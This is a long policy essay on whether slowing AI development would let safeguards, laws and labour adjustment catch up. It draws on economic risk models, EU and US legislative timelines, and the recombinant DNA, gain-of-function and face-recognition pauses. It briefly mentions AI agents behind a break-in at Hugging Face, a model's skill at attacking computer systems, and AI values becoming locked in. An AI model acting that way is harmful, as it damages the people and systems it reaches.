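In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Society moves through a series of risky stages, and the longer each one lasts, the greater its total risk. If a stage carries a risk of 1% a year, the total risk is 18% if society takes 20 years to get through it, but just under 10% if it takes 10.

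A society that stopped at this stage for good would eventually suffer a catastrophe. If the hazard rate h never falls towards zero as technology advances, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't make survival less likely. If h does fall, going faster brings society to safety sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think h could fall because people get richer. In their fuller model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk, by banning dangerous processes or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The yearly risk is

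h = k A^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and k is a constant. If x stays the same, better technology is more dangerous. But β is larger than α, so a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all further growth into safety becomes safer.

A poor society spends nothing on safety because it badly needs the consumption. As it grows richer, it has more to lose and misses the consumption less, so it spends more and more on safety. Existential risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution.

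In one numerical example, technology grows by 2% a year and the risk of catastrophe today is 0.1% a year. The risk keeps rising for about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If growth were permanently half as fast, society would spend twice as long at every level of technology, and the chance would fall to no more than 42%.

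The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In this model, humanity can survive only if doubling people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth less than half as much to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that this condition is realistic. If it doesn't hold, society never gives up enough consumption for safety, and faster growth can make the catastrophe come sooner.

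The result also depends on very strict regulation. In the example, society gives up at least 70% of its potential consumption a century after it starts to pay for safety. The newsletter Faster, please!, in *AI acceleration*, drew on the paper to suggest that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings very strict regulation sooner.

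Real governments may not behave like this planner. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner add in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that an AI system's values might be locked in before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, and the safety measures might then never come.

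The best reply to the argument comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves. They describe a case in which safety improves with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

h = A / (1 + t)²

If the level of technology, A, stays at its starting value of 1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37%. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, where t is the number of years from now, the chance falls to 14%. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t, or faster, it falls to zero. Faster growth is therefore more dangerous for as long as people are waiting for a parliament to act.

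Their main result also concerns speeding up every technology at once, including vaccines and other protections, rather than the effect of slowing AI alone. In their example, even halting all technology for two years at today's risk would lower the chance of survival only from 65% to about 64.9%. The halt would raise the chance of survival overall if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The argument is much stronger against permanent stagnation than against a slowdown of a year or two.

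Developing a technology can also carry risks separate from those of having it. If running two risky experiments together is no more dangerous than running them one after the other, slowing down doesn't change the total risk. If rushing makes each experiment riskier, slowing down is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good planner would respond to faster development with stricter precautions, which could make speed safer. This works best for precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. It works less well for checking AI models for hidden flaws, because each new model needs its own check.

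The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* says that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if rushing adds danger. AI could therefore be advancing too fast even if the paper's argument is right, and finding out would require evidence about AI.

### Money instead of time

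The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it less dangerous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think that the risk from AI is at least that large. His rule for the best level of spending is

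s/(1 − s) = E × p × V

where s is the share of income to spend on safety and p is, in this case, the chance that AI kills everyone. E is the percentage by which p falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of average consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes V about 180. If E is 0.01 and p is 1%, society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

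In Jones's full model, the risk is 1% over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, the average answer was slightly more than 8% of GDP, but about a third of the simulations gave zero because the risk was negligible or spending didn't work. Jones's cautious recommendation is to spend at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

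The spending percentages in Jones's model look too high for the risks he assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' worth of GDP, but Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. In his March 2025 draft, he seems to compare the safety gained from ten years of spending with the cost of one year. With all ten years' costs included, the same formulas give an optimal spending level of zero if the risk is 1%, about 8% of GDP if it is 5%, and about 16% if it is 10%. In a large survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People who accept those figures still have good reason to spend a great deal.

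Spending more on safety research might make a slowdown unnecessary. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's scenario to examine a lab that does more safety research by serving its customers less, without delaying any new model. Customers lose about two months' worth of service over the 18 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller at the start. If the lab also slows its capability research, the chance falls by less than one further percentage point for the same loss of service.

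Those figures come from the forecasters' judgments, but they are the best evidence here that resources can achieve much of what delay would. They also leave a 51% chance of catastrophe. If a regulator wanted the risk from the final model to be no more than about 1% a month, safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, Gan calculates in his paper on risk ceilings. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to it, so this would take at least 17 months. The lab couldn't do this and also build the model in 18 months, because both need the same chips.

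Slowing capability research can also be a cheaper way to make room for safety than taking computing power from customers, who lose more with each unit taken as they have less left. In Gan's model, slowing is the cheaper option once capability research's share of computing spending passes about 64%. According to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan also finds that slowing becomes more attractive when safety work can advance without much computing power, because extra time then helps more than extra chips.

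More money can speed up work on a safeguard only to the extent that the work can be divided among more people. Suppose a safeguard takes three years, two of work that can be divided and one of waiting. Doubling the staff would cut the total to two years. Ten times the staff would cut it to about 14 months, but no budget could cut it below 12 months because the wait would remain.

People can divide up most of the work of searching a hospital's software for weaknesses. Passing a law mostly involves waiting, however many people draft it. Wage insurance is in between, because it needs money for the benefits, but the legislature has to create the scheme first.

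If spending could remove at most a fifth of a 10% risk, rather than half, optimal spending in the corrected version of Jones's model would be about 6% of GDP, and it would lower the risk only to 9.3%. The part of the risk that money can't remove includes any risk whose safeguards need time.

Jones's Covid comparison supports slowing down as much as it supports spending. Americans gave up 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity, which held back the disease until other protections were ready. Gilson reports that Jones favours some way of cooling the race between AI companies and has suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax might also slow AI development a little.

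### Adoption is already slow

Perhaps society already has the time it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that AI's economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

In slides about the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the building of products with it and the spread of those products. He sees a big gap between models and products and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. Adoption takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. A model may pass a medical exam this year, but a hospital still has to buy a product based on it, connect it to patient records, satisfy regulators and persuade doctors to rely on it.

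On this view, organisations and existing regulations already limit how fast AI is deployed, though nobody designed them to do so. Policymakers should build resilience, so that society can absorb harm and recover from it, instead of trying to hold back development. A further slowdown would delay the benefits and, if Gans is right that some harms appear only in use, the discovery of those harms.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) wrote that the fundamental question is whether AI is normal. An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) sympathised with Narayanan's doubts about fast change, and recalled a 2017 prediction that robots would be building skyscrapers in Silicon Valley within eighteen months. But he objected that something as big as electricity still seems "pretty abnormal". Narayanan agreed that everyone should take the technology seriously. *AI is not normal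 technology* (2026), a critical essay, suggests that the thesis that AI is normal is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though this doesn't show that the thesis is wrong.

The more serious objection is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that require adoption. According to a summary of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened before any cautious customer could refuse the agents. Criminals can also use AI to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted it. Organisations that are slow to adopt AI may even be in more danger, because they are also slow to install fixes and new defences.

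AI companies themselves adopt AI quickly. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, thinks this shows that AI is helpful, not that it is about to make "a great leap". He is right that progress may not speed up as much as code output, but a company that wants to use AI can clearly change its work in far less than a decade.

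Second Thoughts also discusses whether developers could build human-level AI inside a laboratory. If they need experience from widespread use, slow adoption will slow development too. Otherwise, a company could build a very dangerous system while most offices are still learning to use the previous one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on jobs, because AI can't replace workers until employers adopt it. A Carnegie Endowment paper places them among "the patient", who expect AI to change work gradually over several decades, and Amodei among "the alarmed", who expect it to replace much white-collar labour in about a decade.

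### Who gains from a slowdown

The companies asking for a slowdown could profit from one. A Financial Times column, which appeared in The Irish Times as *'I told you so' will be too late*, describes several reasons to suspect their motives. Their leaders may want relief from an enormously expensive race, or hope to form a cartel with regulators on their side, or be offering to regulate themselves to keep outside regulation away.

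The timing of some appeals adds to this suspicion. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI. Days earlier, as Scientific American noted, it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Giansiracusa did not think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Warnings that a product is almost too powerful to sell can also work as advertising.

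But people with a stake in the outcome can still be right. The columnist shares some of the suspicions and supports a slowdown anyway, pointing out that governments regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear plants because those industries can do great damage. The companies' motives are a good reason not to let them write the rules or check their own compliance, but they are weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

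Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its design. Under the earlier speed limit of 50% a year, the largest training run grows from 100 units to 338 in three years. A smaller rival that starts at 50 units and doubles every year reaches 100, then 200, and catches up with the leader at the cap in the third year. A common cap erodes the leader's advantage, though it would still save the leader money. An expensive licence would do more to protect incumbents, because a small company has less revenue to pay for it.

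A public body could also reduce the danger of a cartel. The column describes a proposal by two former Treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, for a presidential working group on AI. It would bring competitors together under government supervision, as a similar group does for financial markets.

President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026). An Irish Times headline quotes him calling attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy". His refusal makes an American slowdown much less likely, but it doesn't show what the extra time would achieve. Someone could think that a year of delay would make AI safer and still agree with him that the United States shouldn't risk falling behind China.

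Other opponents say that a slowdown merely postpones the harm, which is true if the time produces no safeguards.

### Useless or too expensive

Only two of the arguments against slowing depend on the claim that extra time doesn't help: the simplest form of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth argument, and the objection that slowing only postpones the problem. Both fail wherever safeguards are developed in the time gained.

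The other arguments are about what a slowdown would sacrifice and whether it is needed. Jones's work suggests that society could buy much of the protection with money, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow adoption already provides enough time. Trump objects that slowing would weaken America's position against China, and for Bostrom the losses include people who would die waiting for cures. People can doubt the companies' motives whatever they think about the value of extra time, since a slowdown could make AI safer while also enriching the companies that support it.

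## Whether extra time produces laws and institutions

Several governments have already passed AI laws, so there is a record of how long such laws take. In at least three cases outside frontier AI, someone stopped risky work, or stopped selling a product, partly to give others time to write rules.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table covers the Act's progress up to the last date in the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

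| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators adopt the Act | June 2024 | 38 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on the most harmful practices apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 79 |
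| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 | 87 |

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. The Commission's original draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add these rules during the negotiations.

For a year after the duties for general-purpose models began, nobody could enforce them. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).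 A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most capable models publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. But he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. That bill was introduced in February 2024, almost two years before a law was in force. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

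These state laws could move quickly partly because they require little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes them as transparency laws, meant to gather evidence for stricter ones later. He now wants regulation modelled on aviation, in which outside experts test each powerful model and the government can block its release. California's law took effect three months after it was signed, but that is a poor guide to how long it would take to set up an agency to run such a system, which no state has done.

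### How far AI gets in the meantime

If an AI capability doubles every four months, it doubles nine times during the passage of a law that takes three years. By that measure, AI is 512 times as capable when the law takes effect as when work on it began. If the capability doubles once a year, it doubles three times and AI is 8 times as capable. The 63 months from the Commission's proposal to the start of its enforcement powers would span about 16 doublings at the faster rate and about five at the slower one.

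According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks had therefore at least tripled in a year. If that rate continued for three years, the length would grow at least 27-fold, to more than 13 hours.

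A short pause makes little difference to such a gap. If AI's capability doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years. A six-month pause, like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, would remove one and a half of those doublings, and AI would still be 181 times as capable at the end of the three years as at the start. Slowing development to a third of its pace for all three years would remove six doublings.

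How fast a law goes out of date also depends on how it is written, so it isn't proportional to these factors. Strict liability can cover a model nobody has imagined yet, whereas a list of required tests may be useless within a year. Amodei says Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its own safety policy. If a company fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models, he writes, 95% of the compliance work may well go to requirements that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Legislatures find it much harder than companies to rewrite their rules, which is why he thought detailed AI laws in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed their target.

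Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they can entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to serious harm. Most of the risk management that Bengio and colleagues describe is still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements. A slowdown would ease the dilemma if evidence about the risks builds up over time, but would help much less if that evidence comes mostly from more capable models.

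### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

The best precedent for buying time comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried about what might escape from the laboratory. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a few colleagues at MIT, and in July they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments.

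The letter combined the two reasons for slowing down. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had procedures for containing them. Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it.

The request was narrow, which probably helped. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the request covered two types of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes they lack, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy). The letter asked only for caution with a third type, which joined other animal DNA to plasmids. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and had the most to lose, also signed.

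The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter. Three working groups had made a preliminary assessment of the hazards. The participants agreed that every experiment should have containment built into its design, matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* adds that they sorted experiments into classes with a level of containment for each. This allowed them to replace the blanket ban with a more refined one and, as *Trust in Science* notes, to lift part of the original ban. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued official guidelines in June 1976.

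The pause led to provisional rules in seven months and official ones in 23, and much of the research could go ahead in between. A treaty from the same period took longer. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, pair Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the conference and almost three years after governments opened it for signature in April 1972. The convention still has no system of inspections.

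The NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar bound researchers who depended on federal grants, but not private companies. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to everyone, but passed none of them. NIH began to relax its guidelines the following year, as scientists became less worried about the hazards.

### Dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly, a type of gain-of-function research. The pause had no set end date and was to last until officials had a policy for deciding which of these experiments to fund.

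During the pause, a federal advisory board on biosecurity met many times, a contractor assessed the risks and benefits, and the National Academies organised two symposia. In December 2017, 38 months after the pause began, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework and NIH lifted the pause. Under the framework, a committee had to examine the riskiest proposals before the department could fund them.

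Later reviews found serious faults in this framework. Funders had to send a proposal to the committee if they "reasonably anticipated" that the research would create an especially dangerous pathogen. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework gave funders no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The advisory board concluded the same year that the framework defined the research needing review too narrowly. By then the committee had reviewed only a handful of projects.

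The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. In May 2025, more than ten years after the original pause, President Trump told officials to replace the policy and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research again in the meantime.

I don't think a longer first pause would have prevented this. The government had more than three years, and the vague wording became a problem only when officials had to apply it to real proposals. The pause did create an institution where none had existed, which gave the auditors something specific to criticise. But this case is evidence against expecting a slowdown to produce a good AI regulator at the first attempt.

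### Face recognition, 2020 to 2026

Amazon's moratorium on police use of its face recognition service, Rekognition, is the closest match to the argument for slowing AI, because the company held back its own AI product and said this was to give legislators time. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using the service for one year. Fortune (2020) reported that critics had argued such software made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

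According to CNN (2020), one rival, Microsoft, said it would not sell to US police until there was a strong national law grounded in human rights, and another, IBM, said it was leaving the market.

CNN counted at least a dozen bills in Congress that dealt with face recognition directly or indirectly, a figure repeated in Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. None had become law by May 2021, when Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice", as AFP reported in Courthouse News. The next month, several Democrats reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using face recognition for surveillance. The bill had failed in the previous session, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*.

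Almost six years after Amazon's announcement, the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) set out options for Congress as it decides "what, if any, action to take" on regulating the technology. One bill would require police to have their systems tested for accuracy and bias every year. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the day in July 2025 when its sponsors introduced the bill and the House referred it to committee. In February 2026, the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) announced another bill, aimed at the immigration agencies.

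Meanwhile, those agencies had expanded their use of the technology. Under a rule that took effect in December 2025, border officers can use face recognition on all noncitizens who enter or leave the country. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that immigration agents scan people's faces with a phone app, and that their agency keeps each photograph for 15 years. A law passed now would have to dismantle some of these programmes, which a law passed in 2021 could have limited before they grew.

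States and cities did more. Within five years, at least 18 states considered bills on police use, and some places, including Vermont, Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed strict limits. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for uses such as continuous surveillance. It is hard to say how much Amazon's moratorium contributed, because the protests that prompted it also influenced state legislators.

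Police could still buy face recognition during the moratorium. NEC, Clearview AI and Ayonix kept selling to them, Biometric Update reported, and Clearview alone had 2,400 active law enforcement accounts, though some were free trials. According to The Independent, most police departments were already buying from lesser-known firms.

### Why biologists got rules and Amazon didn't

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Face recognition |
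|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | The scientists themselves | The government, as funder | Amazon, with Microsoft and IBM |
| Who was to write the rules | The scientists, then NIH | The funder and its advisers | Congress |
| When the pause was to end | After a conference | When a review policy was ready | After one year |
| Commercial rivals | Hardly any existed | Not bound, but few had an interest | Not bound, and kept selling |
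| Result | Provisional rules in 7 months, official ones in 23 | A review framework in 38 months, which auditors later found vague | No general federal law in almost six years |

The biologists who wanted to resume their experiments could write the rules that would allow it, while Amazon was waiting for Congress, which had never agreed to act within the year. Amazon's pause was the only one with a fixed date, but a deadline is useful only if it binds the people who have to do the work, and Congress faced no penalty for missing this one.

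The effect of commercial competition is harder to judge from these cases. Amazon's rivals kept selling, but it isn't clear that Congress would have passed a law if they had stopped. Rivals have more effect on whether a pause reduces harm while it lasts. In 1974 there was no gene-splicing industry yet (Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the earliest companies, two years later), and any laboratory that ignored the letter would have gained a scientific paper rather than a market.

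The biologists also had an easier problem. They already knew from work with dangerous germs how to build a sealed laboratory, and they had to agree on only a few kinds of experiment. An AI law has to cover companies with millions of customers, and there is no agreed method for containing a very capable model. Three cases are far too few to separate the effects of these differences, but I still expect AI to resemble face recognition more than recombinant DNA.

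Congress didn't pass a general law in any of the three cases. The federal rules came from agencies that could attach conditions to their grants. No agency has this power over AI companies, which pay for their research with private money. Executive action is also easy to undo. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety tests.

The face recognition record allows a very rough estimate of how likely Congress is to pass a law if it has extra time. When something hasn't happened in six years, a standard rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of succession) puts its chance in the next year at one in eight. At that rate, two extra years would bring a 23% chance of a law. The chance for AI could well be higher, because voters and legislators now pay far more attention to it than they ever did to face recognition. But it would have to be much higher for a two-year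 slowdown to be a reliable way to get a federal law.

### Whether a pause removes the pressure to legislate

Some people object that legislators act only when they can see a danger, and that a pause would keep them from seeing it. Amodei's history of AI policy gives this objection some support. He writes that it was hard to convince policymakers while AI looked like the latest consumer app, and that their attitude changed in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how well a model could attack computer systems. If development had slowed in 2024, that model would have arrived later, and policymakers might have taken longer to become willing to regulate.

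Legislators seem to act faster on harm they can see. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of federal AI bills, includes one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Signed in May 2025, it targets intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. Victims of these images can tell Congress what happened to them, but no one can yet give similar testimony about a loss of control over AI.

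The timing of a slowdown matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose lawmakers start work only when AI shows some frightening ability, the law takes three years, and AI becomes dangerous after three more doublings in capability. If capability doubles every four months, AI becomes dangerous a year later, two years before the law is ready. If development slows to one doubling a year as soon as the frightening ability appears, the law is ready just in time. But a slowdown that ends before that ability appears only delays the start of lawmakers' work, and the law will still come two years too late.

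This supports slowing down after a clear warning, but it isn't a reason to delay all preparation until then. Agencies can hire staff and companies can start reporting incidents before a warning comes. Amodei says the transparency laws were meant as this kind of preparation, to make a fast reaction possible later. He still worries that governments' current steps are at least a year behind the technology. If so, the warning has already come, at least for cyberattacks.

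Amazon's moratorium is weak evidence for the objection, even though Congress failed to act. Police could still buy face recognition from other companies, and people kept complaining about it, so the moratorium can't have removed much of the pressure on Congress.

A pause can also create pressure for new rules, depending on whom it hurts. Virologists who had lost their funding in 2014 had a strong reason to want a review policy finished. Amazon could end its own moratorium at any time, without waiting for Congress. Microsoft's promise to wait for a national law gave it a stronger reason to want one, though not necessarily a strict one. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft had spent $10 million on federal lobbying in the previous year and that Amazon was one of the ten biggest corporate lobbyists, so both were well placed to influence any law Congress wrote.

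A proposed federal moratorium on face recognition would have gone further by keeping restrictions in place if Congress took no further action. As Reason described it, federal agencies would have had to stop using the technology for surveillance until Congress passed a law with minimum standards of accuracy, including for people of different skin colours, ages and sexes. The weakness of this approach is that Congress has to pass the moratorium first. An AI slowdown could work in the same way, with a speed limit that stays in place until a regulator has the staff and powers to replace it.

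### When the law itself is late

Governments can also use extra time to delay laws. The AI Act gave companies and national authorities two years, from August 2024 to August 2026, to prepare for most of the rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules. It said that member states had been slow to designate the authorities that would supervise companies, and that the technical standards for compliance were not ready.

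The Commission wanted the rules to start when the standards were available, or by a set date at the latest. This would have given some control over the start date to the committees that write the standards, which include the regulated companies' own experts. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), uses fixed dates instead. It gives stand-alone high-risk systems an extra 16 months and AI inside regulated products an extra 12.

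According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, this amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months after it was proposed and six days before the original rules would have started to apply. Legislators had taken more than three years to adopt the AI Act. Postponing a rule is much simpler than writing one, but the comparison shows that European legislators can move quickly when a deadline is near and businesses want relief.

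Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the amendment's most consequential change, but it would be unfair to call the amendment a general retreat. From December 2026, the same law bans AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse images. The Commission also got its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, and those powers matter more than the high-risk rules to someone worried about a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in. The postponement matters most to people wrongly rejected by software for a job or a loan.

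AI development didn't slow down while these authorities and standards fell behind schedule, so the delays don't directly show what would happen in a slowdown. But they occurred because governments had not named their regulators and committees had not finished their documents. Slower AI development would have given the committees fewer new systems to consider, but it would not have made governments name their regulators, and it might have made doing so seem less urgent.

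The postponement will also have effects after it ends, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date can generally keep selling it without meeting the rules as long as the design stays unchanged. Companies therefore have 16 more months to release stand-alone systems that may never have to comply, though many will lose the exemption when their makers redesign them. If the EU had also slowed deployment of new high-risk systems during those months, fewer would escape the rules.

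## Whether extra time eases economic adjustment

A determined legislature could set up wage insurance within months, but a clerk in her fifties can't retrain as a nurse that quickly. How fast AI spreads can therefore matter a great deal to workers, even if it eliminates the same number of jobs in the end.

Suppose an occupation employs 100 people, and three of them retire or leave for ordinary reasons each year. AI then reduces the demand for their work by 30%. If this happens evenly over ten years, employers need three fewer people each year, so they can leave vacancies unfilled and dismiss nobody. If it takes three years, nine people leave anyway and employers dismiss another 21. Each extra year between three and ten prevents three dismissals.

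Slower adjustment still hurts some people. If employers hire nobody in an occupation for ten years, young people who trained for it have to find other work, and layoff counts don't include them.

A pause doesn't help these workers the way pacing does. If a one-year pause only postpones the three-year fall in jobs, employers still need all 100 people during the pause, so they replace the three who leave and dismiss 21 later. The pause helps only if people use it to prepare, for instance if employers fill vacancies with temporary staff, students choose another field or workers save money. Workers need gradual change or long notice, whereas a safeguard only has to be ready by a certain date.

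### How slowly workers move

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) estimate how quickly American workers left jobs that technology or trade had undermined. Machines and software began replacing routine work, such as clerical and production jobs, on a large scale in the mid-1980s. By 2007, the pay of people who had held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% behind that of comparable workers. Their model reproduces this relative decline in pay when only 2.7% of the affected workers move to an unaffected job each year. For workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports, the figure is 1.8%.

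If 2.7% of the remaining workers move each year, 8% will have moved after three years and 24% after ten. Two extra years would let about 5% move, or 9% including retirement and new entrants at the model's rate of 2% a year. Amodei's "extra year or two" would therefore hardly change where people work, though it might make a real difference to alignment research.

Routine automation took about two decades, far more time than any proposed AI slowdown would provide, but the government still made up for little of what workers lost. According to estimates that Lehr and Restrepo cite, government transfers rose by only about 10 cents for each dollar of earnings that Americans lost to imports or industrial robots. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers displaced by trade, replaced less than one cent per dollar of losses from trade.

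### Taxing automation for a while

Economists have asked whether a government should slow automation to help affected workers. Three detailed models support doing so with a small, temporary tax, each for a different reason.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a worker can't earn more for a task than it would cost to have a machine do it. A tax on the machine therefore supports the pay of people still doing that task. Apart from a smaller term for everyone else's wages, the best tax in a single automated occupation is

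tax rate = (W / M) × G × S

W is the total pay of workers still in the occupation, and M is what firms spend on the machines. G is how much more an extra dollar is worth to these workers than to the average person, and S is the percentage by which their pay falls when firms use 1% more machines.

Suppose W is 60, M is 40, G is 0.3 and S is 0.2. The best tax is then 9%. Some years later, W has fallen to 30 because many workers have left, M has risen to 90 because the machines have spread, and G has fallen to 0.2 because the remaining workers are less badly off. With S unchanged, the best tax is now 1.3%. It eventually reaches zero because there are no workers left for it to help.

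If workers can save, the best policy in this model prevents all automation for four to five years. A modest tax is enough because machines are at first barely cheaper than workers. The delay gives workers time to save and look for other jobs before their pay falls.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume that people choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and can never switch. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only people's incomes, not their occupations. If it offers generous support to everyone with a low income, well-paid non-routine workers, such as engineers, can work a few hours a week and claim it too. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which makes working less to claim support less attractive and lets the government be more generous. The tax is no longer needed once the routine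 workers who were already in the labour force have retired.

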